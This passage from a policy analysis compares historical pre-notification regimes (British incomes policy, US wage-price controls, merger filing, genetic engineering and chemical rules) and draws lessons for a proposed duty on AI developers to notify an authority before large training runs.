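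Enforcing the Act against determined opponents would have been difficult. When the government froze a pay rise for drivers who delivered cars from the Longbridge factory in Birmingham, they refused to carry return loads. The Attorney General received the details, but the drivers were not prosecuted because there was no proof that they meant to force their employers to pay. Lord Blyton, who supported the bill, said that if 250,000 miners went on strike there would not be enough gaols to hold them.

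The Board could also examine only a tiny share of decisions. Robert Carr, for the Conservative opposition, said in 1967 that it could handle 20 or 30 references a year out of hundreds of thousands of pay and price decisions. Castle's figures imply about 40 a year, still a very small fraction. Carr also complained that ministers increasingly picked on small and relatively weak groups. The Great Yarmouth case fits that description, though the Board also examined large industries.

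### The Price Commission

The Conservatives won the 1970 election and abolished the Board. But as inflation rose, they froze pay and prices for 90 days in November 1972 and then created the Price Commission and the Pay Board under the Counter-Inflation Act 1973.

The Price Commission applied a written code. Under the Treasury's *Counter-Inflation (Price and Pay Code) Order 1973* (1973), a company could raise a price only if its total costs per unit had risen, and by no more than that rise. Only certain "allowable" cost increases since 30 September 1972 counted, and the company had to absorb part of them through higher productivity. Exports, second-hand goods and most fresh food were not controlled. The Commission's staff could check many notices against a company's accounts, whereas the National Board had made a broad judgement about each case.

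The duty to notify now varied with a company's size. Manufacturers with annual sales above £50 million had to give 28 days' notice of a price rise, medium-sized companies had to report it afterwards, and smaller ones only had to keep records. The limits on prices applied to all of them. The Commission could therefore concentrate on the companies that affected the most customers and still investigate a smaller company if somebody complained.

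In 1977 a new Act replaced much of this calculation with discretion. The Commission had 28 days to decide whether to investigate a notified rise, and an investigation could hold the price down for up to three more months. If the Commission's report opposed the increase, the minister could restrict the price for up to a year. A safeguard let a company under investigation raise its prices enough to protect a minimum level of profit. Labour removed that safeguard in 1979 because it made many freezes ineffective, but the Conservatives won the election that May and soon abolished price control.

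### Ford and the 5 per cent limit

Labour returned to power in 1974 and ended statutory control of pay, abolishing the Pay Board under the *Prices Act 1974*. In 1975 the TUC agreed to a limit of £6 a week on pay rises, and most unions kept to it. Annual inflation fell from nearly 27 per cent in August 1975 to about 13 per cent the following summer. A deep recession and other factors also helped to bring it down, but the limit shows that a non-statutory norm can hold for a while when the organisations that have to apply it have agreed to it.

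The TUC did not agree to the 5 per cent pay norm that the government set in July 1978. No law stopped employers from paying more, but the government could threaten to withhold contracts and discretionary aid from companies that did. It had already begun to write its pay guidelines into its contracts with suppliers.

Ford's British subsidiary offered its workers 5 per cent. They went on strike in September, and after about nine weeks the company settled for around 17 per cent. On 28 November the government announced sanctions against Ford, including an end to official purchases of its vehicles. The Conservatives attacked the use of public contracts to punish a company that had broken no law. On 13 December the House of Commons voted against the sanctions by 285 to 283, after several left-wing Labour members refused to support the government. The Prime Minister, James Callaghan, won a vote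 of confidence the next day but gave up the sanctions.

Everyone knew what Ford had paid, so poor detection does not explain the failure. For Ford, the strike that had already stopped its factories was plainly worse than losing government orders. Although the government had tried to avoid legislation, it still needed a parliamentary majority to keep using its leverage. Lorry drivers and public sector workers soon demanded far more than 5 per cent, in the strikes that became known as the Winter of Discontent.

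### American guideposts and tiers

President Kennedy's economic advisers published their wage-price guideposts in January 1962. Under the guideposts, pay should rise no faster than long-run productivity growth across the economy, which the advisers later put at 3.2 per cent a year. An industry whose productivity grew faster than average should cut its prices. The guideposts created no duty to notify anybody and no penalty for exceeding them.

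That April the chairman of US Steel, Roger Blough, handed Kennedy an announcement that the company was raising its prices by about 3.5 per cent. The company was releasing it at the same time, so Kennedy had no time to object in private. He denounced the increase, the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry, and the Defense Department steered orders to steelmakers that had kept their old prices. When some competitors refused to raise their prices too, US Steel withdrew the increase within three days.

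The government's use of public contracts as leverage worked against US Steel, though it later failed against Ford. US Steel sold a standard product and its customers could switch to cheaper rivals, so the government was adding to existing market pressure. It could not repeat the effort for every company. By 1966 unemployment was low, and striking airline mechanics won a settlement well above the guideposts, which soon lost what influence they had.

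President Nixon froze pay and prices for 90 days on 15 August 1971, using powers that Congress had given him the year before. In November the government replaced the freeze with limits on increases and divided companies and groups of workers into three tiers.

| | Notice before the increase | Report afterwards | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prices, by annual sales** | $100 million or more | $50 million to $100 million | Below $50 million |
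| **Pay, by number of workers** | 5,000 or more | 1,000 to 4,999 | Below 1,000 |

The bottom tier still had to obey the limits, and inspectors could check its members. The top tier for prices contained roughly 1,500 companies with nearly half of all sales, and the bottom tier contained millions of businesses. A fairly small office could therefore learn of a large share of price rises before they happened. This worked less well for pay, because most American workers were in groups too small for the top tier.

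In January 1973 the US government dropped most advance notice requirements and relied on companies to apply the standards themselves. Prices then accelerated, and in June Nixon imposed a second freeze, this time on prices alone. World food prices were rising sharply and the American economy was growing fast, so the acceleration doesn't prove that advance notice had been holding prices down. The government brought back advance notice for large companies that summer and let the remaining controls lapse at the end of April 1974.

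### What happened to pay and prices

Most companies and unions that the British government asked to notify or wait seem to have done so, at least in the 1960s. The policy's record on reducing inflation is much worse.

In 1968 Lord Erroll compared wage rises under pay restraint with and without legal powers. Weekly wage rates rose by 3.8 per cent during the freeze and severe restraint, from July 1966 to June 1967. By January 1968 they were 8 per cent above their July 1966 level, so they had risen by about 4 per cent in the next seven months, slightly more than in the previous eleven. Over a similar period from July 1961, when a Conservative government had called for a pay pause without legal powers, they rose by only 5.7 per cent. Erroll concluded that compulsion had postponed increases without preventing them, and he cited the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, an independent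 research body, in support.

He was an opponent comparing two episodes that suited his argument, and economic conditions differed between them. Economists have since tried to allow for such differences by estimating what would have happened to pay or prices without a policy. Three of these studies have been particularly influential.

In *Incomes Policy* (1970), Richard Lipsey and Michael Parkin used British quarterly data from the late 1940s to the late 1960s to estimate how wage growth varied with unemployment, price growth and changes in union membership. They made separate estimates for periods with and without an incomes policy. A one-percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with wage growth about 2.4 points lower when no policy was in force, but only about 0.4 points lower under a policy, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

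On these estimates, incomes policies held wages down only when unemployment was below about 1.8 per cent. Above that level, wages grew faster with a policy than without one. A likely reason is that unions treated the official norm as a minimum. A weak union that would have won 2 per cent in a slack labour market could point to a norm of 3.5 per cent and ask for that.

Critics objected that Lipsey and Parkin measured wage growth over a whole year but did so every quarter, so neighbouring observations overlapped and the results looked more certain than they were. Governments also tended to adopt policies when inflation was already a problem, which makes periods with a policy hard to compare with periods without one. Most of the policies in the data came before the 1966 Act, so the study provides evidence about incomes policy in general but little evidence about statutory notice.

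In *Incomes Policy and Wage Inflation* (1978), Brian Henry and Paul Ormerod estimated an equation for British wages from 1961 to 1977, with separate terms for the periods when each policy was in force and the periods just afterwards. Some policies reduced wage growth while they lasted, but wages then rose faster than the equation would otherwise predict, and the extra growth roughly cancelled the earlier restraint. This fits a view of bargaining in which workers aim for a certain standard of living, so a union adds whatever its members lost under one policy to its next claim.

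The result depends partly on which quarters Henry and Ormerod counted as catching up, and the 1970s are hard to model. In 1974, for example, pay under many agreements rose automatically with prices just as oil became much more expensive. Still, the pattern matches Erroll's figures for the 1960s, which came from a different kind of comparison.

In *The 1971–1974 Controls Program and the Price Level* (1981), Alan Blinder and William Newton found a similar rebound in the United States. They built a monthly measure of the share of consumer prices under control and estimated how prices would have moved without the programme. By February 1974 controls had lowered the price level, excluding food and energy, by 3 to 4 per cent. Prices then caught up quickly as the government removed the controls, and ended up between zero and 2 per cent below where they would otherwise have been. Most of the burst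 of inflation in these prices during 1974 came from ending the controls.

Each of the three studies estimates the effect of a whole policy, not of notice or delay alone, and limits on increases probably accounted for most of that effect. The studies do suggest, however, that delaying a price or pay rise has little lasting effect if the reason for it remains when the delay ends.

### How far the comparison with training runs goes

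Like the companies in the American top tier, frontier developers are few and large, and a regulator can identify them in advance. Belfield expected one or two frontier runs a year, which would give an authority far less work than the National Board had with its 40 or so references. Carr's complaint that officials could examine only a few cases, chosen unfairly, would therefore mostly not apply. A legislature could also use tiers, requiring full notice from the largest developers and imposing lighter duties on others.

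Companies also plan large training runs well before starting them, as they usually did with price rises. They can postpone either, but they lose something by waiting. Delay can therefore serve as a sanction in both cases, as it can under merger waiting periods.

Pay policy had to cover millions of separate bargains, a difficulty that does not arise with training runs. Any group of workers who saw another group get more could demand the same, so one breach could spread through the economy. Millions of people also had a direct interest in breaking the rules, and a government could not prosecute them all. A rule for a handful of developers would face strong resistance from rich companies, but probably not widespread strikes like those of the Winter of Discontent.

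The rebound matters less for a notice rule because its goal is different. A price rise that comes six months late still defeats most of the purpose of a policy against inflation, but a notice rule can serve its purpose even if the training run goes ahead a month later, as long as officials used the month to check the security of the weights and arrange tests. However, the developer could also use the month to buy more chips, prepare more data and start a larger run than it first planned, much as a union might add its lost pay to its next claim. The authority would then have checked an outdated plan, unless the company had to report the change.

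Price and pay rises were also much easier to discover than training runs. Customers saw the new price and workers saw their pay packets, so a company that skipped the notice could not hide the increase for long. Even so, public complaints achieved little by themselves. The government received about 4,500 representations about price rises in the nine months after the 1966 Act, and a minister told Parliament that approaching the firms had led to a withdrawal in 21 known cases (Hansard, 1967). Many of the complaints were duplicates or concerned rises from before the freeze. A training run produces no price tag or pay packet, so an authority would receive even fewer complaints.

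The 1967 Act let British ministers restore a price or wage to its earlier level, so a company that ignored the rules gained little by acting first. An authority could order an AI developer to delete a model that it had trained without notice, but the staff would still know what they had learned from the run, and somebody might already have copied the weights.

Stewart's promise that cooperation would not leave a company worse off would also be harder to keep. He could apply the same delay to any employer in Britain, but a government that delays a training run at home cannot delay a developer abroad, and the company that waits will know this.

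## Merger notification and its waiting period

In 1976, while governments were giving up on compulsory notice of price rises, the US Congress created a notice system for mergers that has lasted almost fifty years. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act requires companies planning a large merger to tell the federal government and then wait before completing it. If officials don't step in during the wait, the merger can go ahead. Congress has since changed who must give notice, and economists have used that change to measure the effects of notice.

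### Why Congress wanted to hear first

American law forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department enforce it. Before 1976, companies often completed a merger before either agency had studied it, and an agency that objected then had to sue to break up the merged company.

Undoing a completed merger could take many years. El Paso Natural Gas bought a potential rival, Pacific Northwest Pipeline, in 1957, and the government sued the same year. In 1964 the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give the company up, but the separation took until 1974. In other cases judges declined to undo a merger even after finding it unlawful, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report*. By the time a court rules, the merged company may have closed offices, combined factories and lost the staff who could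 have run the two halves separately.

The 1976 Act gave the agencies time to assess a merger before the companies combined, without changing the test for whether it was illegal.

### One deal from filing to court

In July 2024 Edwards Lifesciences, an American maker of heart valves, agreed to buy JenaValve Technology for $945 million. JenaValve was testing a device that treats a leaking heart valve without open-heart surgery.

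Companies must report a deal only if its value reaches a minimum, which rises each year with the size of the economy. The minimum has been $133.9 million since 17 February 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026). For most deals, one party must also have assets or annual sales of at least $267.8 million, and the other about a tenth of that. When Edwards signed its deal, the minimum was $119.5 million, and the deal was worth nearly eight times that.

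The buyer and seller each file a form describing their businesses, their industry and the deal, and attach certain internal documents about it. The filing fee now ranges from $35,000 to $2.46 million, depending on the deal's value.

The companies then usually wait 30 days, though they can ask the agencies to end the wait early. The agencies agreed in 861 of 1,133 deals in the 2020 fiscal year, in none of 780 in 2023, and in 265 of 911 in 2025. The burden on harmless deals therefore depends considerably on whether officials are willing to end the wait early.

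An agency with doubts can issue a "second request" for more information before the 30 days run out. The companies then cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed. Gathering the documents can take months, and companies often agree to give the agency extra time, so an investigation can last much longer than the two 30-day periods. On 6 August 2025, the FTC moved to block Edwards's purchase of JenaValve, more than a year after Edwards had signed the deal.

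If the agency does nothing by the end of the waiting period, the companies may complete the deal. This doesn't make the merger lawful, and the agency can still sue later. To stop the deal before completion, the agency must get an injunction from a federal judge. JenaValve (2025) announced that it would join Edwards, its buyer, in defending the sale in court, but in January 2026 a judge sided with the FTC after a six-day hearing, and the companies abandoned the deal.

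Judges sometimes refuse to block a merger. In March 2025 the FTC sued to stop the investment firm GTCR from combining the two largest makers of coatings for medical devices. The FTC lost, although the lawsuit had already led the companies to sell part of one business.

Few deals go to court. The FTC counted 2,006 reported deals in the year to September 2025, and the agencies could have issued a second request in 1,944 of them.

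| | Deals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open to a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| One agency began an initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| One agency issued a second request | 41 | 2.1% |

The agencies took action against 18 deals that year, including two that the companies were not required to report. They gave larger deals much more attention, issuing second requests for four of the 19 worth over $10 billion. They issued about as many second requests as Britain's National Board for Prices and Incomes received references in a year, but they have a better choice of cases because they see nearly every large merger before deciding which to examine.

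### How much officials may ask

The agencies used much the same form from 1978 until February 2025, when they introduced a longer one that asked for more about the companies' ownership and the markets they compete in. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down the new form.

The court found that the FTC had not shown, as it had to, that the extra information was "necessary and appropriate" for assessing mergers. The FTC had also not shown that the benefits justified the cost, which it estimated at three times that of the old form, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay* (2026). Mondaq's *Merger Filing Update* reports the judge's observation that the FTC investigates only about 8 per cent of reported mergers, so the other 92 per cent of filers would pay more for no benefit. The FTC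 could not point to illegal mergers it had missed because of the old form. JD Supra's *Court Vacates the 2024 FTC HSR Filing Rule* (2026) adds that the court faulted the FTC for not considering a lighter alternative, voluntary requests for more information in the cases that needed it.

The old form is back in force, though companies may still use the new one. According to National Law Review's *HSR Form Dispute* (2026), an appeals court has paused the FTC's appeal until 31 December 2026 while the agencies work on a replacement they hope to propose by the end of the year.

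An authority that received notices of training runs could face the same challenge if it later asked for more information. The legislature could list the required contents in the statute, but AI changes so fast that a fixed list would soon be out of date. Giving the authority express power to revise the list might work better. The cost argument would also be weaker for training runs, since a handful of developers would fill in the form, rather than the parties to 2,000 mergers.

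The judge's 92 per cent also covers only mergers that companies reported. Notice may have the further benefit of deterring harmful mergers, because companies know officials will hear of them.

### What happened when Congress exempted smaller deals

In February 2001 Congress raised the minimum size of a reportable deal from $15 million to $50 million. Reported deals fell from 4,926 in the 2000 fiscal year to 1,187 in 2002. Part of this drop came from the end of a merger boom, but much of it came from the new threshold. Antitrust law still applied to the smaller mergers, but companies no longer had to report them.

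In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), Thomas Wollmann used this change to compare newly exempt deals with larger deals that companies still had to report, before and after 2001. He also separated mergers between companies in the same industry, which are the most likely to reduce competition, from other mergers. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Same-industry mergers rose sharply among these deals but not among the larger ones, so the end of the boom can't easily explain the result.

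The study suggests that notice alerts officials to deals and deters some mergers. Officials rarely investigated deals they had not heard about in advance, though they had the right to. Companies also seem to have proposed more mergers with competitors once they no longer had to report them. A merger within an industry is not necessarily illegal, so Wollmann's figures do not show how many of the extra deals a court would have stopped.

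His later study of American dialysis clinics, *How to Get Away with Merger* (2020), comes closer to that question, because patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far. When a purchase was large enough to report, the FTC usually made the buyer sell clinics in places where it would have faced little competition. The FTC let almost all similar purchases below the threshold go ahead.

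Companies can also adjust a deal to stay below the threshold. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for this in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), a study of more than 16,000 drug projects. Buyers were about a quarter less likely to continue developing a drug if it overlapped with one of their own products. They estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", intended to eliminate a future competitor.

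They then compared deals worth up to 5 per cent less than the reporting threshold with deals worth up to 5 per cent more. Purchases of overlapping projects clustered just below the threshold, but other purchases did not. An ordinary cause, such as a habit of agreeing on round numbers, should have produced clustering in both groups. Drug companies therefore apparently took care to avoid notifying regulators mainly when they had reason to fear the consequences.

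*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023), by John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart, found the same pattern across industries. There were about 40 per cent more deals just below the notification threshold than expected from the number at nearby values. These deals more often had terms that left room to state a lower price, such as payments that depended on later results. Afterwards, share values, profit margins and product prices rose at both the buyer and its competitors. This suggests weaker competition, because a merger that only made the buyer more efficient should have hurt its competitors.

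These studies can't show what managers intended, and their data may omit deals that companies disguised well. Together, they are still good evidence that compulsory notice does more than create paperwork. They also suggest that companies will exploit a threshold when they can influence the number it depends on, and developers may be able to do the same with a compute threshold.

### Penalties for closing early or not filing

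A company that breaks the notice or waiting rules can owe up to $53,088 for each day of the violation. It can break them even before the deal formally closes, which lawyers call gun jumping. XCL Resources and Verdun Oil, which were under common management, agreed to buy another oil producer, EP Energy, for $1.4 billion. The FTC alleged that EP let them take over significant parts of its daily business during the waiting period, including a decision to stop drilling new wells. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, about 0.4 per cent of the purchase price, and a court entered the final judgment in February 2026.

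Edwards is an unusually clear example of avoidance. The day before it signed the JenaValve deal, it bought JenaValve's only competitor, JC Medical, from Genesis MedTech for $115 million plus possible later payments. This was just below the $119.5 million threshold, and Edwards did not file. Mondaq's *FTC Secures Record USD12 Million Penalty For HSR Avoidance* (2026) quotes an email in which Edwards assured JenaValve that the purchase was "below the threshold! Intentional". But Edwards had also agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis, and the FTC (2026) treated that investment as part of the price. American rules let the agencies ignore any arrangement that companies make to avoid filing.

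Edwards and Genesis settled in July 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. The $12 million settlement was about 16 per cent of the maximum penalty for 721 days. The FTC discovered the arrangement only because it was already investigating the JenaValve deal (National Law Review, *FTC Settlement Signals Continued Scrutiny of HSR Avoidance*, 2026). If Edwards had bought only JC Medical, officials might never have read the email.

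Six weeks later KKR, a large investment firm, agreed to pay $250 million to settle Justice Department allegations of violations in at least 16 deals in 2021 and 2022. According to Mondaq's *Another HSR Penalty Record* (2026), the allegations included leaving documents out of at least ten filings, altering documents in at least eight, and completing two deals without filing at all. KKR said it had acted in good faith and settled to avoid the cost of a trial. *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations* (Medina, Whittaker and Lang, 2026) reports that a court approved the settlement on 28 August. The KKR case shows that an authority can receive a notice on time and still learn too little if the company has removed important passages.

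The agencies generally don't seek a penalty from a company that failed to file by accident, has no earlier violation, and files promptly with an acceptable explanation once it notices the mistake. They received 31 such late filings in the 2025 fiscal year. This leniency gives companies a reason to report their own mistakes, which an authority needs them to do if it can't easily discover violations itself.

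### Britain makes notice compulsory

Until 2022, companies in Britain could choose whether to tell the government about a takeover that might affect national security. Ministers could intervene in deals they heard about, and did so on security grounds about a dozen times in nearly two decades. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, made notice compulsory in 17 sensitive sectors, including artificial intelligence.

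A buyer must notify the government and wait for approval if its stake in a company active in one of these sectors would rise above 25 or 50 per cent, or reach 75 per cent. Unlike the American system, this amounts to licensing, though with deadlines for officials. A deal completed without approval is legally void, as Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Act Reforms* explains, so the buyer does not own what it paid for. The buyer also risks a fine of up to 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, and the individuals responsible can go to prison.

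The government received 865 notifications in the year to March 2023 and 1,324 in the year to March 2026. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) divides the latest total into 1,135 compulsory notices, 147 voluntary ones and 42 requests to validate a deal after the fact. A buyer who discovers that it missed a compulsory filing has a strong reason to request validation, because the deal is void and the buyer may otherwise be unable to sell the company or borrow against it.

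Notice is still voluntary for deals outside the compulsory rules. The government can call in many of these deals for review up to five years after completion, and White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) mentions this risk as a reason to file anyway. Castle's reserve powers over pay may have worked in much the same way.

Officials approve most deals quickly. According to Bristows, they called in 54 of the 1,220 notified deals they reviewed in the latest year, or 4.4 per cent, for a full assessment. They also called in six unnotified deals that they had found by monitoring the market. The year's reviews led to nine orders imposing conditions or prohibitions, down from 17 the year before, and only one blocked a deal outright.

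The actual wait is longer than the formal timetable. The first review lasts up to 30 working days, but it starts only when officials accept a filing as complete. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) puts the average time to acceptance at 11 working days. In a full assessment, requests for information then pause the clock. A law on training runs would also need a deadline for accepting notices, or officials could lengthen the standstill by being slow to accept them.

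Mandatory notification clearly brought in far more notices, but its effect on Britain's safety is harder to judge, because the new law covered more kinds of deal than ministers had watched before and nobody can observe the harm that a blocked or altered takeover would have done. The rules on AI also caught many deals of little interest. AI accounted for the fourth-highest number of notifications in 2024–25, and the government now plans to exclude companies that only use or license ordinary AI products, according to KPMG's *What is in, what is out*. Because the Act applies to changes of ownership, an investor would need approval to buy 26 per cent of a British AI developer, but the developer could train a very large model without telling anyone.

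### How a training run differs from a merger

A merger needs at least two parties, and each has reasons to make sure the other follows the rules. Genesis, the seller of JC Medical, paid $2 million of the penalty. Banks and lawyers also have to agree that the deal can legally close. A developer that owns its data centre, however, can start a training run without anyone else's agreement. If it rents computing power, the cloud company could serve as the second party, and a law could require it to ask for proof of notice before renting out a very large number of chips.

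A merger also has a closing date, when ownership changes hands and the companies usually tell their investors and customers, so it is easy to see whether they waited. A training run often follows weeks of small trials on the same computers, and a developer could plausibly describe the first days of the real run as another trial. The law would have to define the start of a run precisely, for instance as the moment a developer begins a computation it expects to exceed the threshold.

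Merger filings describe an agreement whose terms are mostly settled, but changes still cause problems. American clearance lapses if the companies do not complete the deal within a year, and the agencies are considering whether companies should have to file again when they restructure a deal late in the process, according to Mondaq's *FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Premerger Form*. Training plans change much more, and requiring a new notice and a new 30-day wait for every adjustment would be unreasonable. Requiring developers to report only large changes, such as a planned increase in training compute of more than a quarter, might be a workable compromise.

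In the same request for comment, the agencies ask whether companies should have to report deals in which they license a start-up's technology and hire its staff without buying the start-up, as Microsoft did in 2024 with Inflection, an AI developer. Developers might likewise find ways to gain the benefits of a large run without doing anything that the law calls a training run, for example by improving a model that someone else has trained.

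The most serious difference is that officials who object to a merger have a law to enforce. The FTC could stop Edwards because American law already forbade mergers that may substantially reduce competition, and judges have applied that rule for decades. Without it, the FTC would have had 30 days to read about the deal but no grounds for going to court. A judge deciding whether to stop a training run would need a comparable rule about which runs are unlawful. If a legislature copied only the waiting period, officials would have time to ask questions and check security, but the developer could go ahead after the wait whatever the officials had found.

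A legislature also could not copy the British penalty of voiding the transaction. Share ownership exists only in law, so Parliament can declare that a transfer never took effect. Model weights are files that would work just as well after a legislature declared the training run void.

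## Genetic engineering and new chemicals

In 1976, the year Congress passed the merger law, the United States also adopted rules for genetic engineering and a notice system for new chemicals. Both are closer matches for a training run than mergers are, because nobody knew how dangerous an engineered bacterium or an untested chemical might be, whereas judges already had a test for harmful mergers. Britain made notice of genetic engineering compulsory, while the United States relied on conditions attached to research grants. The chemicals law can be compared before and after 2016, when Congress changed what happens if officials fail to answer a notice.

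### The moratorium and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, usually a bacterium that would then copy it. Biologists hoped to use the technique, called recombinant DNA, to make bacteria produce human proteins such as insulin. Some feared that it could also create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from a cancer virus, and that these might escape from a laboratory.

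In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to put off the experiments that most worried the group. The moratorium lasted about seven months, with no confirmed breaches. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that increased with the estimated risk.

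Only a few laboratories could do these experiments, and some of the leading researchers had signed the letter. By waiting, they risked losing a scientific race, but hardly anyone had money at stake yet. The moratorium therefore shows that a small profession can keep to a short voluntary pause, but it is much weaker evidence that companies that have spent hundreds of millions of dollars would do the same.

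### American rules that came with the grant

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar approach into guidelines. NIH (1976) announced on 23 June that the guidelines would apply to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. They banned a few kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to four levels of containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to sealed, specially built laboratories (P4).

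A researcher described the planned experiments in the grant application and proposed a containment level. The university's biosafety committee certified the laboratory, and NIH's reviewers checked the proposed level. The researcher couldn't get the money until the reviewers were satisfied, so the guidelines needed no fixed notice period and worked much like licensing for grantees.

It did not cover anyone else. An interagency committee persuaded the other federal agencies to impose the same conditions on the researchers they funded, but a company that paid for its own research could still ignore them. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), most industries chose to comply. Many companies sent NIH details of their work for approval.

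In March 1977 the interagency committee recommended a law that would cover everyone. Congress considered several bills that year and the next, but biologists lobbied against them, the evidence of danger weakened, and none passed. Some cities acted on their own. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend P3 research while a citizens' board studied it. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the city council then let the work resume under standards slightly stricter than NIH's. The Cambridge ordinance applied to any laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the research, but a company could avoid it by setting up elsewhere.

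### Britain makes notice compulsory

Britain also began with a voluntary system. In 1976 the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, whose members included scientists, trade unionists, managers and representatives of the public. Researchers sent the group their proposals, and it advised them on containment. Companies were uneasy about showing commercial plans to such a mixed committee, and AI developers would probably feel the same about a notice that many people could read.

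From 1 August 1978, regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 required anyone planning genetic manipulation to notify the advisory group and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, before starting. The duty depended on the activity, so it covered both company and university laboratories.

When Leo Abse asked in Parliament why the regulations required only notification, the minister, John Grant, replied that the 1974 Act already provided the means to protect workers and the public (Hansard, 1978). HSE's inspectors could order an employer to stop any dangerous work, so they needed to know where genetic manipulation was happening more than they needed a new power over it. Few countries have an equivalent general power over AI training, so a law that copied only the British duty to notify would achieve less.

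### Breaches and relaxation

The best-known American breach happened in early 1977 at the University of California, San Francisco. Researchers racing other laboratories to clone the rat insulin gene used a vector (the loop of DNA that carries a gene into a bacterium) that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the result and repeated the work with another vector after NIH certified it in April. The laboratory's directors announced their success at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach, which became public only that autumn. The certified vector was technically inferior and apparently less safe, so following the rule may have slightly increased the risk.

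In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the approval his university required. NIH later withdrew some of his funding, a penalty it could not have imposed on a company funded entirely by investors.

Both of these breaches involved university researchers with federal grants. It is unclear whether companies behaved better, because no federal inspector was checking their laboratories against the guidelines, and the claim that industry complied rests largely on what companies chose to report. Companies also had good reasons to cooperate while Congress was considering bills, and complying soon became cheaper.

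By 1978 scientists had concluded that the original guidelines were stricter than necessary. NIH relaxed them that December and then revised them about every three months. An agency can easily revise guidelines, but a statute that listed the containment level for each experiment might have kept the 1976 levels in force for years. Britain kept much of this flexibility by putting the duty to notify in regulations and leaving the risk categories to the advisory group's guidance. A law on training runs could similarly impose the duty to notify and let an authority adjust the compute threshold.

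The American guidelines worked fairly well because universities did most of the research and needed grants. Today private companies carry out the largest training runs with money from investors and customers. A condition on research grants would mostly reach academics, who rarely train models anywhere near that size. A condition on government contracts would reach more developers, but a company could give up the contract, as Ford in effect did in 1978.

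### Britain's waits today

HSE later began to treat routine and risky work differently. The Scientist's *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering* described a proposal under which scientists would give one general notice and then individual notice of certain high-risk experiments. *The Genetic Manipulation Regulations 1989* replaced the 1978 rules and added a duty to assess the risks.

Under *The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014*, users now sort their work with micro-organisms into four classes, and the class determines how long they must wait before starting.

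| Class | Risk | What HSE must receive | When work may start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | One notice of the premises | Once HSE acknowledges that notice |
| 2 | Low | A notice of the work | At a new site, after 45 days unless HSE objects; at an established site, once HSE acknowledges the notice |
| 3 and 4 | Medium and high | An application for consent | Once HSE consents, with a decision due within 90 days for a new site and 45 days for an established one |

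HSE has 10 working days to acknowledge a class 2 notice, so an experienced laboratory may wait two weeks or less. The regulations require only notice for some work, let other work start if HSE does not object in time, and require a licence only for the work that could do the most harm. HSE's *GMOs and the law* says class 1 work remains open to inspection, which matters because users classify their own work and might choose too low a class.

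Users must also report significant changes to notified work, but they can send a new telephone number or address by email or letter, according to HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?* A law on training runs could likewise require developers to report significant changes of plan and let them send minor updates by email or letter.

The British classes would be harder to copy. Biologists can usually infer something about the danger of an altered organism from what they know about the original, but a training plan provides much less information about the finished model.

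### New chemicals before 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. Until 2016, the company could go ahead after 90 days unless EPA found an unreasonable risk and took action. The merger waiting period works similarly.

The law did not require companies to test a chemical before sending the notice, and most didn't. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported EPA's estimate that about 15 per cent of notices included any health or safety test data. EPA's scientists had to predict a chemical's effects from its structure and from similar substances. Companies also had little incentive to run tests, because a bad result might have given EPA grounds to act, while a notice with little data left officials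 90 days to review the chemical with little evidence.

Before 2016, EPA made formal findings on only about 20 per cent of notices, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It dropped the other 80 per cent from further review and let the chemicals go to market. Many of those chemicals were presumably harmless, and officials used some judgement in dropping a case after a first look. But outsiders could not tell whether officials were satisfied or were too busy to pursue a doubt.

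### A duty to decide

Since June 2016, EPA has had to make a finding on every new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. If the information is insufficient, EPA must issue an order that restricts the chemical or requires tests. Missing data can now delay the company, whereas previously it mainly hampered the officials.

The official review period is still 90 days, but reviews take much longer. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) reports how long EPA took to review the standard notices it finished each year.

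| Year finished | 90 days or less | 91 to 180 days | More than 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 2018 | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| 2019 | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| 2020 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| 2021 | 6% | 24% | 71% |
| 2022, to mid-May | 0% | 10% | 90% |

EPA looks slow in this table in years when it clears many old cases, so the figures don't show how long a company filing in one of those years could expect to wait. Still, 10 per cent of the notices EPA received in 2018 were pending in May 2022.

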